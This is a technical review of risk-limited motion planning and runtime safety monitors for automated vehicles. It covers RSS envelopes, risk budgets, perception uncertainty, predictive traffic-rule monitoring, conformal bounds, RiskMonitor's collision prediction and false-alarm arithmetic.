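
### Beliefs about other drivers

To estimate $\rho$, the planner has to predict how the drivers around it will behave. Bernhard and Knoll assume that each one follows the Intelligent Driver Model, a standard formula that gives a driver's acceleration from the current speeds and the gap ahead. They treat one parameter, the time gap the driver wants to keep, as an unknown between 0 and 4 s. The planner divides this range into 16 intervals of 0.25 s and treats each interval as a hypothesis. Every time it observes a driver's action, it updates the probability of each hypothesis for that driver. If a driver closes up to half a second behind the next car, the hypotheses with short gaps become more likely, and the planner no longer predicts that this driver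 will make room.

It then builds a tree of possible futures. In each round, it draws one hypothesis for every other driver, tries an action for the ego vehicle, such as braking at 5 m/s² or changing lanes, and simulates the responses. It continues this way for up to ten steps, which get longer towards the end and together cover 11 seconds. Within a hypothesis, the search concentrates on the responses that are worst for the ego vehicle, because random sampling would rarely find them. At the end of the round, it passes the time spent outside the envelope and the time in collision back up the tree, so that every action gets its own estimates of $\rho_{env}$ and $\rho_{col}$.

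The search chooses between actions by a score with two penalties. Apart from a bonus for actions it has rarely tried, the score is

$$Q - \lambda_{env}\,\rho_{env} - \lambda_{col}\,\rho_{col},$$

where $Q$ is the expected reward for reaching the goal. An engineer would normally have to choose the weights $\lambda$ by hand, which raises the problem of exchange rates between rules again. Here the search adjusts them itself after each round:

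$$\lambda_{env} \leftarrow \lambda_{env} + \alpha\,(\rho_{env} - \beta),$$

with a step size $\alpha$ that shrinks over time. If the preferred action has an envelope risk of 0.3 and $\beta$ is 0.2, the penalty rises. If the risk is 0.1, the penalty falls and the planner can afford to be bolder. The engineer sets only $\beta$.

Sometimes the planner can make the best use of the allowance only by choosing between actions at random. Suppose waiting has a risk of 0.05, merging has a risk of 0.35, and $\beta$ is 0.2. The planner may then pick each with a probability of one half, which gives an expected risk of exactly 0.2. The limit holds on average, but the car takes the 0.35 risk in half of these situations. Bernhard concedes that this randomness makes it harder to argue that the car is safe, but replies that human drivers also vary their behaviour at random. That is true, but anyone investigating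 why a car cut in would have to accept a random choice as part of the explanation.

### The limit in simulation

Bernhard and Knoll tested the planner in simulated dense traffic at 30 to 50 km/h, where the ego vehicle had to either enter an occupied freeway lane or turn left across two busy lanes. For each setting of $\beta$, they ran 100 scenarios of up to six seconds. The simulated drivers differed in five parameters, some of which changed during the run, while the planner's model was deliberately incomplete and had only one unknown. They also tested a version of the planner that had exact information about how the other drivers would behave.

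In the freeway entry, the observed share of time outside the envelope closely followed $\beta$ for values below 0.8. In the left turn it did not, because a low $\beta$ kept the car waiting at the edge of the intersection, so it spent less time outside the envelope than $\beta$ allowed. The comparison planners, which traded violations against progress in a single reward, showed no clear relation between the specified and the observed risk.

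Collisions appeared from $\beta$ = 0.6 with the incomplete model of other drivers, but at no setting with the exact model. Zero collisions in 100 runs is still compatible with a true collision rate of up to 3%, which would be far too high for merging onto a freeway.

For the freeway entry, Bernhard and Knoll suggest a $\beta$ of up to 0.4 and note that this resembles the violation risk of people changing lanes, which they put at about 10% to 40%. The comparison is weak because $\beta$ limits a share of time, whereas the finding that one lane change in four is unsafe refers to a share of lane changes. A lane change counts as unsafe even if the gap is too short for only an instant. The origin of the 40% is also unclear, since one of their two sources is the analysis that classified 39.83% of lane changes as safe, which leaves about 60% unsafe. *Quantification of Actual Road User Behavior* instead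 suggests using the overall distribution of drivers' compliance with the rules to help shape the rewards in reinforcement learning.

Bernhard's thesis repeats the experiment in somewhat different traffic, with less favourable results:

| | Bernhard and Knoll | Bernhard's thesis |
|---|---|---|
| Observed risk follows β in the freeway entry | below 0.8 | up to 0.2 |
| Collisions with the incomplete driver model | from 0.6 | from 0.2 |
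| Collisions with the exact driver model | none | none in the freeway entry, from 0.2 in the left turn |
| Suggested β | up to 0.4 | up to 0.1 |

The suggested limit fell to a quarter of its earlier value within about a year, which shows how strongly it depends on the test conditions. In the thesis, a planner with a fixed penalty for violations was almost as successful in the freeway entry and caused fewer collisions when $\beta$ was 0.2 or higher. The new method has the advantage that an engineer can set the share of time spent outside the envelope and get roughly that share, at least for small values. Even then, the share is an average, and some individual runs exceeded the limit.

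The value of $\beta$ also changes how the car drives. When changing lanes at 0.1, it drifts towards the target lane and drives straight for a moment before crossing the line, as people do to signal that they are coming, whereas at 0.6 it cuts in abruptly just in front of the car behind. In the left turn at 0.1, it creeps into the near lane until the traffic there brakes, then waits in that lane for a gap in the far one. Nobody programmed this two-stage turn, and a human driver might well do the same, but the ego vehicle blocks a lane while it waits, and $\beta$ does not measure the inconvenience to others.

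All planners in the 2021 tests used 20,000 search rounds per decision, and Bernhard and Knoll do not claim that their planner runs in real time. The thesis reports that the optimisation needed to choose an action takes more than 200 microseconds. At one such step per round, a decision takes at least four seconds, but a car needs a new decision about every 200 milliseconds. Bernhard therefore splits the work among up to 64 parallel searches, each with 200 milliseconds. At $\beta$ = 0.1, these runs had no collisions and stayed close to the limit. The computer ran the searches one after another, so the result assumes hardware that can run 64 at once without slowing down.

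A second way to save time is to have a neural network estimate the risk and reward of each action, so the search does not have to simulate every future to the end. The risk calculation then depends partly on a learned model. In the freeway entry, adding the network nearly doubled the success rate compared with search alone in the same time. It brought no benefit over parallel search in the left turn, where its estimates were much less accurate.

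### Spending a risk budget

A planner recomputes its plan several times a second, so each plan can meet a risk limit while the whole drive exceeds it. *Planning on a (Risk) Budget* (Huang, Huang et al., 2021) shows this with a racetrack that has two sharp curves and a driver who is allowed a total crash risk of 10%. Taking the first curve at 100 mph carries a 10% chance of crashing, as does taking the second at 90 mph. Both are safe at 70 mph.

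The first plan is to take the first curve fast and the second slowly, which carries exactly the allowed 10% risk of a crash. If the car gets through the first curve, the planner computes a new plan with a fresh limit of 10%, and the car takes the second curve fast as well. The overall chance of a crash is $0.1 + 0.9\cdot 0.1 = 0.19$, although each plan stayed within the limit.

Their remedy is to give the planner a fixed risk budget, to which each step may add a small allowance. Before each action, the planner deducts the collision risk of that action and of an emergency stop begun in the state that follows. If no plan fits within the remaining budget, the vehicle stops. On the racetrack, the car would use up the budget in the first curve and have to slow down for the second. Huang and colleagues prove that the total collision risk stays below the starting budget plus the allowances, provided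 the probabilities are right.

They tested this in a simulated trailer yard, where another vehicle turned left across the ego vehicle's path. With a budget of 1%, the new planner collided in 1.0% of 1,000 runs. A planner that renewed its limit each time collided in 0.1%, because its forecasts were more pessimistic and the scene contained just one risky moment. The overshoot from the racetrack did not occur. In a second scene with a budget of one in a million, no planner collided in 1,000 runs, but that is too few runs to show whether any of them met the limit. The new planner reached its goal at 9.6% lower cost than the one with the renewed limit.

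Huang and colleagues also ran their planner on a real 12-tonne truck, with virtual vehicles as obstacles. The risk budget was $10^{-5}$, with $10^{-6}$ added per step. If the truck adds that amount at each of its 20 plans a second, the permitted risk reaches about 7% after an hour, so these values suit only short manoeuvres. In the proof, a stationary vehicle also counts as safe even if another vehicle drives into it, which is reasonable in a yard but dangerous in a freeway lane.

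The limit $\beta$ has the same weakness as the renewed limit on the racetrack, since $\rho$ covers only future time. With $\beta$ = 0.1 and a plan of 11 seconds, the car may spend the next 1.1 seconds outside its envelope if the plan keeps it inside afterwards. A fifth of a second later, it can make the same plan again, so it could stay outside indefinitely even though every plan obeys the limit. The averages for small $\beta$ in Bernhard's simulations show no sign of this, but the scenes were short. A running allowance for time outside the envelope would prevent it. The allowance could start at 1.1 seconds, shrink by the time the car actually spends outside, and grow by 0.1 seconds per second of driving.

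### Envelopes for uncertain measurements

So far the planner has had the exact position of every road user. Sensors make errors, so a car can be outside its envelope while its measurements place it inside. In *Risk-Based Safety Envelopes for Autonomous Vehicles Under Perception Uncertainty*, Bernhard, Hart and colleagues (2022) enlarge the RSS envelope so that the probability of the true envelope being larger than the applied one stays below a set threshold.

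The calculation is simple when only one quantity is uncertain. With the two cars at 20 m/s, the required gap is 36.3 m. If the measured speed of the car ahead has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1 m/s, there is a 5% chance that the car is travelling below 18.4 m/s. It would then stop sooner, so a following distance of 40.3 m is needed to keep the risk of being too close at 5%. Reducing that risk to 1% requires 41.8 m. If the standard deviation is 2 m/s instead, the 5% threshold requires 43.9 m. When several positions and speeds are uncertain, many combinations of errors can lead to the same total probability, so Bernhard and colleagues search iteratively for the worst case.

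They compared the method with other safety designs in a simulated highway merge and reported that the threshold lets engineers trade safety against performance. The larger envelope also brings back the original problem, since a car that needs more room finds fewer gaps it can merge into.

The allowances for perception errors and for time outside the envelope add up. If the applied envelope is too small at most 5% of the time, and the car is outside it at most 10% of the time, the car may be outside the true envelope up to 15% of the time. Bernhard's thesis suggests combining the two risks but does not specify how. The 5% figure depends on the perception system reporting its errors accurately. If a sensor reports a standard deviation of 1 m/s when the true value is 2 m/s, the margin will be 4 m instead of the required 7.6 m.

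An earlier scheme, perceptual uncertainty-aware RSS, compares actions instead of distances. According to *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021), an action is a potential hazard under this scheme if it appears safe based on the car's perception but not based on a reference system. The review also covers a related measure, "incurred severity", which compares the worst outcomes of the actions that would follow from each view of the scene. Perception errors that don't change the action are therefore not counted, however large they are.

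### Errors that endanger the plan

Wider margins help when another car's speed is measured slightly wrong, but they don't help when the sensors miss that car altogether, because there is no measurement to put a margin around. Software can sometimes detect such a fault, for example when the radar picks up an obstacle and the camera does not. But these faults are frequent, and a self-driving car that braked for every one of them would hardly be usable.

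*Task-Aware Risk Estimation of Perception Failures for Autonomous Vehicles* (Antonante, Veer and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that raises an alarm only if a perception fault endangers the current plan. Missing a car in the ego vehicle's path endangers the plan, for example, but missing one parked in a side street usually doesn't. When a separate detector reports a fault, the method constructs alternative scenes that could be the real one, such as the perceived scene plus an obstacle detected by radar. A learned predictor then generates 1,000 possible futures for the perceived scene and 1,000 for the alternatives, and the method gives each future a danger score based on distances and relative speeds.

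The method compares the two sets of scores. It sets a threshold $\theta$ that nearly all futures of the perceived scene stay below, for instance 99% of them. The relative risk is the probability that the danger in the alternative scene is above $\theta$ when the danger in the perceived scene is not:

$$P(B > \theta \mid A \le \theta),$$

where $A$ is the danger score in the perceived scene and $B$ the score in the alternative. If a cautious estimate of this probability exceeds 90%, the alarm sounds. Because $\theta$ adapts to the scene, a car that cuts in does not trigger the alarm if the perception system has seen it correctly and the only error concerns a distant cyclist.

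Antonante and colleagues built 100 simulated scenes with faults such as missed or falsely detected obstacles and wrong speeds. The fault led to a collision in 24 scenes. Their method raised an alarm in 22 of these and in 5 of the 76 harmless scenes. Its F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that were correct with the share of dangerous scenes detected, was 0.86, compared with 0.43 for a method based on collision probability and 0.39 for one based on worst-case reachability. Those two methods detected about as many dangerous scenes, but roughly three in four of their alarms were false. The new method's alarm came on average 4.72 seconds before the collision (median 3.03 seconds), and each calculation took 0.29 seconds.

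The experiment does not test the hardest part of the method, which is constructing alternative scenes from sensor data. Its alternative scenes were the true state of the simulation with a little noise added, so the method always had a nearly correct scene to compare with. In a real car, the method would have to infer what it had missed from conflicts between sensors. If all the sensors missed the same pedestrian, there would be no conflict from which to construct an alternative scene.

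The statistical guarantee does not cover the best result either. The cautious estimate allows for an error of

$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\alpha)}{2n}}$$

in each distribution, where $1-\alpha$ is the required confidence and $n$ the number of samples. At 90% confidence and 1,000 samples, $\varepsilon$ is 0.039. To bound the 99% threshold from above, the formula then needs a score that 102.9% of the samples stay below, which does not exist. Applied literally, the formula would never raise an alarm at this setting, so the program presumably uses the largest sampled score instead. About 15,000 samples would be needed for the guarantee to apply. At a threshold of 95% it does apply, and the F1 score is 0.79.

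### When the car is unsure of its own position

Errors in the ego vehicle's position affect its estimated distance to everything it locates on the map. In *Belief-Space Residual Risk for Automated Driving under Localization Uncertainty*, Karunainayagam, Gehrke and Diermeyer (2026) study how these errors change the "residual risk", which is the risk of a system with some defect minus the risk of the same system without it in the same traffic. They average the residual risk over the positions where the car might be. If the position errors of the ego vehicle and another vehicle are independent and normally distributed, their variances add. For example, if each error has a standard deviation of 1 m, the error in the distance between the cars has a standard deviation of about 1.4 m.

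The experiment used four locations from drone recordings of traffic in Munich and increased the standard deviation of the car's position from 0 to 2 m. The simulated car drove at 30 km/h and reacted with a fixed delay, so some risk remained even with perfect positioning.

| Location | Residual risk with exact position | With growing uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Straight road 1 | 0.49 | generally rises, with dips |
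| Straight road 2 | 0.12 | generally rises, with dips |
| T-junction | 0.94 | stays high |
| Large intersection | 0.97 | falls slightly, then stays high |

The average risk calculated for a car at an intersection can fall as its position becomes less certain, even though the car is no safer. If the estimated position is at one of the most dangerous points, the positions around it are less dangerous, and including them lowers the average. Similarly, when the best estimate puts two cars on a collision course, worse measurements can lower the calculated collision probability because they make a miss seem more likely. A wrapper that loosens its limits when average risk falls would therefore allow bolder driving when positioning is poor.

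Bernhard and colleagues avoid this with their threshold, because an envelope that covers 95% of the possible states grows as those states spread out. Karunainayagam and colleagues also calculate how often the residual risk exceeds a fixed level. This share rose on both straight roads and at the T-junction, and stayed high at the intersection.

The numbers are rough because most of them rest on 30 sampled positions, and two on only 15. The program discarded any sampled position that was outside the drivable area or in a gap in the map and drew another, so the averages leave out cases in which the car is off the road without detecting it. Karunainayagam and colleagues acknowledge the small samples and the fixed speed.

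### From time outside the envelope to crashes

A limit on violations is useful for safety only if fewer violations mean fewer crashes. Bernhard proposes a simple link for a given manoeuvre:

$$P_{col} = \beta \cdot P_{violate\to col},$$

where the last factor is the probability that a violation ends in a collision, assuming that the other drivers keep to their own envelopes. With $\beta$ = 0.1 and a factor of one in a thousand, the result is one collision in 10,000 lane changes. The factor is an illustration, since nobody has measured it, and the result is not reassuring. A fleet that makes a million such lane changes would have about 100 collisions.

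The formula also mixes two units. $\beta$ is a share of time, but the second factor is the chance of a crash per violation, however long the violation lasts. In the example with four futures, those with a violation have a total probability of 0.7 and the one with a crash has a probability of 0.1, so one violation in seven ends in a crash. Multiplying this fraction by the envelope risk of 0.35 gives 0.05, half the true crash probability. A consistent formula would either replace $\beta$ with the chance of a violation per manoeuvre or replace the second factor with the number of crashes per second spent outside the envelope.

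Even with matching units, the factor would have to stay roughly constant, and the simulations suggest that it does not. With the same limit of $\beta$ = 0.6 in the freeway entry, the planner with the exact driver model had no collisions, while the planner with the incomplete model did. Outside the envelope, the car relies on its forecast of what others will do, so the number of crashes depends on how good that forecast is. A planner also chooses when to violate the envelope, and it gains most from doing so where the gaps are tightest. We therefore cannot assume that a machine's violations lead to crashes at the same rate as human violations, even at the same $\beta$.

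Bernhard wants to determine the factor from many recorded and simulated scenes, separately for different traffic densities, speeds and envelope parameters, and thinks that including the severity of violations would improve the estimate. Showing with 95% confidence that fewer than one violation in a thousand ends in a crash requires observing about 3,000 violations without a crash. A fleet with $\beta$ = 0.1 would collect those quickly, but it would put at risk people who had not agreed to the test. A new version of the planner or predictor could also change the rate. Simulation avoids the danger, but its result depends on how realistically the simulated drivers react when a car cuts in.

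## Warning of a violation before it happens

The ego vehicle is about to cross an intersection on green at 20 m/s, while another car approaches the red light on the side road at 15 m/s. The other car's stop line is 12 m before the point where their paths cross. If its driver runs the light, the violation begins at the line, 0.8 s before the car reaches that point. With a response time of 0.5 s and braking at 6 m/s², the ego vehicle needs 43 m to stop, which it covers in about 2.2 s at its current speed. A monitor that only detects violations already under way would raise its alarm about 1.4 s too late.

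At the last moment when a warning would be useful, the other car is still 20.5 m from the line, and its driver could stop by braking at 5.5 m/s². A timely alarm therefore has to sound while the driver can still avoid the violation. Some drivers who trigger it will stop, so even a very good monitor will have false alarms in a case like this.

Some methods adjust a prediction once they observe a violation. In *Predictive Monitoring of Traffic Rules*, Gressenbuch and Althoff consider these methods suitable for speeding but possibly too slow for a car that runs a red light. Their criticism covers set-based prediction, which Althoff helped develop.

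### Three ways to look ahead

The most obvious design predicts the motion and then evaluates the rule on the predicted path. Engineers can change the rule without retraining anything, and the monitor can report which part of the rule will fail and when. But predictors are trained to be close to the real path on average, and predicting a rare violation correctly improves the training score very little. A forecast that is typically off by 0.76 m can be very good and still not show whether a car will end up just inside or just outside its required gap.

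Gressenbuch and Althoff compared this design with networks that predict the violation directly. The input to their networks is the robustness, over the last 1.6 seconds, of the rule and of its parts, such as the margin to the safe distance and how far one car is inside another's lane. For each 0.2-second step of the next 4 seconds, the networks predict whether the car will break the rule. The data came from highD, which contains 110,000 vehicle paths recorded on German highways.

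| Rule | Time steps in violation | Direct prediction compared with predicting the path first |
|---|---|---|
| Keep to the speed limit | 36.65% | equally good |
| Keep a safe distance | 11.47% | better |
| Do not brake hard without reason | 0.02% | better up to 2.4 s ahead, then worse |

The comparison uses a score that gives finding violations twice the weight of avoiding false alarms. The score doesn't separate violations that begin within the 4 seconds from those already under way, so on a highway a monitor can do well on the speed limit by predicting that anyone speeding now will continue. Unnecessary braking is a better test of early warning because it starts suddenly, and the networks failed to predict it more than about 2 seconds ahead. Gressenbuch and Althoff point out that such braking has, by definition, no apparent reason that a network could learn to detect. They report no computing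 times.

Direct prediction also makes the envelope's parameters harder to change. If engineers change the response time or the assumed braking in the safe-distance rule, the old training labels no longer match the rule and the network needs retraining.

A monitor can also forecast the violation measure itself, as a probability distribution. Sharifi, Stocco and Briand (2024) tested this in *System Safety Monitoring of Learned Components Using Temporal Metric Forecasting*, on a simulated car that a neural network steered from camera images in clear weather, fog, rain and snow. A violation meant being 5 m or more from the centreline. The forecasting models predicted the car's deviation over the next 3 seconds from the weather and the last 3 seconds of deviations and steering outputs. They did not use the steering network's internals.

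With a distribution, engineers can choose how small a chance of a violation should trigger the alarm. These are the results for the most accurate of the four models:

| Alarm if the forecast chance of a violation is at least | Correct alarms | Violations found |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 88.0% | 62.7% |
| 5% | 71.4% | 91.8% |
| 2.5% | 67.9% | 94.9% |
| 0.5% | 60.5% | 98.5% |

A forecast took about 2 milliseconds on a data-centre graphics processor. The driving data were limited to 175 episodes averaging 17.5 seconds. The test used the last part of each episode, so the model had already trained on the same drive in the same weather.

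The same model also monitored a simulated aircraft taxiing along a runway in 1,996 scenarios. With the 0.5% threshold, it found nearly every departure from the 5 m limit around the centreline, and 92.4% of its alarms were correct. For a 5° limit on heading, it found 93.2% of violations, but only 30.8% of its alarms were correct. Sharifi and colleagues attribute the lower precision to heading violations being rarer. The centreline result is easier to achieve than it looks, because in many runs the aircraft followed an imaginary line more than 5 m to one side, and it is not hard to forecast that such a violation will continue.

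### Extrapolating without a model

The third design needs no training. Henzinger, Kresse and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive Monitoring of Black-Box Dynamical Systems*, estimate speed and acceleration from the latest measurements and extend the motion with a Taylor polynomial, a standard way to approximate a smooth curve near a point. With three measurements $x_{-2}$, $x_{-1}$ and $x_0$, taken $\tau$ seconds apart, the prediction for $s$ seconds ahead is

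$$x_0 + s\,\frac{x_0 - x_{-1}}{\tau} + \frac{s^2}{2}\cdot\frac{x_0 - 2x_{-1} + x_{-2}}{\tau^2}.$$

Without the last term, this is the classic time-to-collision measure, which assumes that speeds stay constant.

Suppose two cars drive at 20 m/s with a gap of 20 m, and the one in front starts to brake at 4 m/s². Measured every tenth of a second, the gap is 20.00, 19.98 and 19.92 m. It is now shrinking at 0.6 m/s, and at that rate the time-to-collision is 33 seconds. Including the acceleration of −4 m/s² puts the collision 3.0 seconds away, which is almost exactly right if the rear car doesn't react.

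Henzinger and colleagues compared the two methods on a simulated one-tenth-scale racing car that had to stay more than 0.5 m from the edge of the track. False alarms are given as a share of the time steps that were not followed by a violation.

| Controller and horizon | Violations found, Taylor | Violations found, time-to-collision | False alarms, Taylor | False alarms, time-to-collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
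| Follows a planned path, 0.5 s | 99.9% | 95.4% | 1.4% | 4.2% |
| Follows a planned path, 1 s | 99.1% | 87.0% | 9.9% | 23.6% |
| Steers towards free space, 0.5 s | 99.3% | 80.8% | 5.4% | 1.8% |
| Steers towards free space, 1 s | 99.7% | 91.1% | 26.2% | 19.8% |

The controller that steers towards free space drives less smoothly, and extrapolating a brief jerk produces false alarms. In a second test, a simulated F-16 had to stay within a range of altitudes. Both methods found every violation, but the Taylor method raised 20,309 false alarms and time-to-collision raised 298,477. Each prediction took about 1 to 2 milliseconds on a personal computer.

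The method has an error bound that grows quickly with the prediction horizon. If the acceleration can change by up to 10 m/s² per second, the main term of the bound is 0.2 m after half a second, 1.7 m after one second and 45 m after three. For a true black box, the limit on how fast the acceleration can change is unknown, so a monitor cannot compute the bound without an additional assumption.

The bound also doesn't account for measurement errors. In the example with two cars, an error of 2 cm in the middle measurement is enough to make the estimated acceleration zero, which hides the braking. Real systems would have to smooth the measurements, which adds delay. Extrapolation is therefore most useful for the last second or so before a violation. It can't predict that a driver will brake for a light that has just turned red, but a learned predictor may be able to.

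### A bound on future robustness

Any of these forecasts can be wrong. *Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification* (Lindemann et al., 2023) shows how conformal prediction can use past errors to calculate a margin of error for a whole traffic rule.

For each of 99 recorded encounters, engineers compute the robustness $\hat\rho$ of the rule on the predicted motion and subtract the robustness $\rho$ on the real motion. A positive difference means that the forecast was too optimistic. If $C$ is the 95th smallest difference, then for the next encounter

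$$\rho \ge \hat\rho - C$$

with a probability of at least 95%. If $C$ is 1.5 m and the forecast has a margin of 2 m, the bound is +0.5 m and the monitor stays silent. With a forecast margin of 1 m, the bound is −0.5 m and it raises an alarm.

The robustness of the whole rule is a single number, so this method doesn't need a separate bound for every time step. Lindemann and colleagues also describe an indirect method, which bounds the position at each step and takes the lowest robustness possible within those bounds. It tends to be more cautious, but it shows which part of the rule is at risk and when.

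The 95% guarantee means that the real robustness is below the bound in at most 5% of all encounters, not that the monitor detects 95% of violations. If only 1% of encounters end in a violation, a monitor that is switched off misses every violation and still stays within the 5%. To guarantee a detection rate, engineers have to calibrate on violations alone. With 19 recorded violations, they can set the alarm threshold at the least alarming score among them. The next violation then has a 95% chance of triggering the alarm, if it comes from the same distribution. This calibration doesn't limit the number of false alarms, and for serious violations even 19 recordings may be hard to get.

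A later version from the same group allows for distribution shift, as long as new situations differ from the recorded ones by no more than a stated amount. The idea is simplest with total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. If this distance is at most 3%, a bound that holds with 98% probability on the old distribution still holds with 95% on the new one. With 99 recordings, $C$ becomes the 98th smallest difference instead of the 95th. Someone has to justify the 3%, however, and a new city or planner may change traffic by much more.

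### RiskMonitor and the limits of a geometric check

An end-to-end planner often predicts the paths of other road users as well as its own, so the monitor that needs the least computation checks whether these predicted paths collide. In *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested how well this check works for four planners with fixed weights on nuScenes, a collection of real drives. They counted a plan as a collision if it came within 1 m of another road user's recorded position in the next 3 seconds. Between 7.4% and 8.1% of plans met this definition. This is not a crash rate, because the definition includes near misses and the recorded traffic could not react.

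The geometric check applies the same 1 m rule to the most likely path that the planner predicts for each road user. It is usually right when it finds an overlap, but it finds one in only 45% to 61% of the collisions. All other plans score zero, whether another car will pass at 1.1 m or no one is nearby. An engineer who wants to catch more collisions therefore cannot lower the threshold, and can only pick additional alarms at random from the many plans that score zero.

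Xiong and colleagues therefore trained two monitors. RiskMonitor-T takes as input the planner's tokens, the internal lists of numbers from which the planner computes the ego vehicle's path and predicts the paths of other road users. RiskMonitor-G also receives the geometry, including the distance between each road user's predicted position and the ego vehicle's planned position at half-second intervals. Both learn from recorded outcomes to predict which plans will end in a collision. The planner's developers have to give the monitors access to these intermediate outputs, so the planner is not a strict black box.

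The table shows what share of alarms is correct when the threshold is set to catch half or 70% of all collisions.

| Planner | Half caught: geometric check | Half: RiskMonitor-T | Half: RiskMonitor-G | 70% caught: geometric check | 70%: RiskMonitor-T | 70%: RiskMonitor-G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 57.9% | 33.5% | 63.1% | 19.3% | 23.9% | 37.2% |
| VAD | 27.7% | 35.4% | 46.5% | 11.1% | 22.7% | 37.4% |
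| GenAD | 66.0% | 41.7% | 59.3% | 14.7% | 31.3% | 42.8% |
| SparseDrive | 72.8% | 43.3% | 54.3% | 15.2% | 28.0% | 36.8% |

When both methods are set to catch half of all collisions, the check is still competitive with RiskMonitor-G and is ahead on two planners, though not by a statistically significant amount. When they are set to catch 70%, the check's precision drops sharply and RiskMonitor-G is clearly ahead. Given one plan that ends in a collision and one that doesn't, RiskMonitor-G scores the dangerous one higher in about 90% of cases, compared with 72% to 79% for the check.

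In average precision (a summary of precision over all thresholds), RiskMonitor-T, which uses only the tokens, did not differ significantly from the hand-written check on any planner. Combining the tokens with the geometry improved the results. On UniAD, the combination raised average precision by 17 percentage points over RiskMonitor-T, and a component that scores each road user separately added another 9.

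RiskMonitor-G can be worse at predicting collisions with objects that the planner has not detected. Such objects were involved in 11% to 21% of the collisions. With a threshold that flags 10% of harmless plans, the monitor caught 78.8% of UniAD's collisions with detected objects but only 17.5% of those with missed ones. On VAD and SparseDrive, it caught similar shares of both. UniAD gives the monitor only the road users it tracks, so the monitor had nothing to score when UniAD tracked no vehicles. Xiong and colleagues excluded these moments, 1,369 of 6,019, from the UniAD results. In a real car, this would be a serious gap, because the monitor would give no warning when the planner failed to detect any of the vehicles present.

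They also let the alarms trigger full braking in a simulator of dangerous scenes, with UniAD as the planner:

| Scene | No monitor | Geometric check | RiskMonitor-T | RiskMonitor-G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stationary obstacle | 36.6% | 1.4% | 6.0% | 0.6% |
| Car from the side | 70.0% | 16.8% | 30.0% | 14.8% |
| Oncoming car | 85.2% | 81.6% | 43.6% | 55.6% |
| Average collision rate | 63.9% | 33.3% | 26.5% | 23.7% |

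The learned monitors are most useful against oncoming cars, where the simple geometric rule hardly helps. For stationary obstacles, that rule is nearly as good as RiskMonitor-G. But every scene was designed to be dangerous, so braking too often did not count against a monitor. Xiong and colleagues say they do not claim the system is ready for the road.

### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose one in 10,000 time windows contains a hazard, and a monitor detects 95% of hazards while raising a false alarm in 1% of harmless windows. In a million windows, there are 100 hazards, of which it detects 95. It also raises 9,999 false alarms. The share of alarms that are real is

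$$\frac{95}{95 + 9{,}999} \approx 0.94\%,$$

or fewer than 1 in 100. With one window per second, the car meets a hazard every 2.8 hours on average and its monitor raises about 36 false alarms an hour. A human driver would soon ignore them, and a car that braked hard each time would be a danger to the traffic behind.

In a test set where 8% of windows are hazardous, as in the nuScenes tests, 89% of the same monitor's alarms would be correct. Precision measured on a benchmark where hazards are more common than on the road therefore does not carry over to real driving. The share of hazards detected and the rate of false alarms carry over better, if the situations are similar.

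For half of the alarms to be real, the monitor must raise a false alarm in at most about one of 10,500 harmless windows. To show this with 95% confidence, it would have to run for almost nine hours without a false alarm if the windows were independent, and longer in practice because successive windows overlap. The nuScenes test drives last 50 minutes in total. When Xiong and colleagues grouped successive alarms into events, RiskMonitor-G found 34% to 54% of the collision episodes at a rate of one false alarm every two minutes, and 71% to 84% at one every 30 seconds. They note that a rate suitable for deployment, such as one false alarm an hour, cannot be measured on so little data.

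Requiring two monitors to agree before raising an alarm can greatly reduce false alarms. If each has the rates above and their errors are independent, together they detect 90% of hazards and raise a false alarm in 0.01% of harmless windows, and 47% of their alarms are correct. Independence is hard to achieve, though, because two monitors that read the same camera-based object list will often be wrong together. Requiring one monitor to repeat its alarm in several successive windows also suffers from correlated errors, and it shortens the warning time.

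The right threshold depends on what the alarm does. If a missed hazard costs $c_m$ and a needless reaction costs $c_f$, reacting pays off when the probability of a hazard exceeds

$$\frac{c_f}{c_f + c_m}.$$

If missing a hazard is 1,000 times as bad as reacting to a false alarm, a reaction is justified once the probability of a hazard exceeds about 0.1%. Even a monitor whose alarms are false 99 times in 100 is then worth acting on. That ratio may hold for easing off the accelerator, but not for an emergency stop on a busy highway. The same forecast can therefore justify a mild reaction at a low threshold and a strong one at a much higher threshold.

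This calculation requires true probabilities, which a trained monitor usually doesn't output. Gressenbuch and Althoff removed harmless examples until violations made up 40% of the training examples, which helps a network learn rare events but inflates its outputs. For unnecessary braking, which occurs in 0.02% of time steps, an output of 50% would correspond to a true probability of about 0.03% if the changed proportions were the only distortion. RiskMonitor's training also over-represents collisions, and Xiong and colleagues leave the calibration of its scores to future work.

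### Finding the law that applies

The monitors described so far warn of violations of rules that someone has already written down. A car also has to know which of several hundred provisions apply at a given place and moment. Jian, Yu and colleagues (2026) use a language model for this in *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving*. They divided Chinese traffic law into 310 provisions and trained the model to link each one to a catalogue of 227 scene features, such as a T-intersection or a crosswalk. If a scene contains all the features a provision requires, the system retrieves the provision and the language model turns it into a list of what the car must or must not do.

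Jian and colleagues installed their monitor in the boot of the cars at a national competition in China. Twenty automated driving systems from research institutions drove on real roads with simulated traffic added, in 15 scenarios designed to provoke violations. More than half of the systems failed to yield properly to emergency vehicles, oncoming traffic or pedestrians at crosswalks. Seventeen of the 20 (85%) illegally crossed lane markings, such as a double solid line. The researchers suspect that many systems represent other road users only as physical objects and do not represent who has priority.

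This monitor works in real time but checks the path the car has already driven, so it detects violations rather than predicting them. Applying the same rules to the planned path could give a warning, at least for lane-marking violations, which do not depend on what other drivers do next. Warning of a failure to yield would also require a forecast of what other road users will do.

Experts confirmed the violations that the monitor reported, which is good evidence that it raises few false alarms but weaker evidence that it misses few violations. Its rules also contain errors. When the model linked provisions to scene features, it found 95% of the correct features, but about a quarter of the links it made were wrong. If a provision has a wrong extra condition, the system will fail to retrieve it in scenes where it applies. Unlike a noisy sensor reading, this error repeats every time the car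 encounters the same kind of scene.

### Comparing a plan with its stated reason

Some recent driving models write a short explanation before they produce a path, for example that the car will change to the left lane because the traffic ahead is slow. The explanation can serve as a rule for this one situation. Before the car moves, a monitor can check whether the path does what the explanation describes and warn if it does not.

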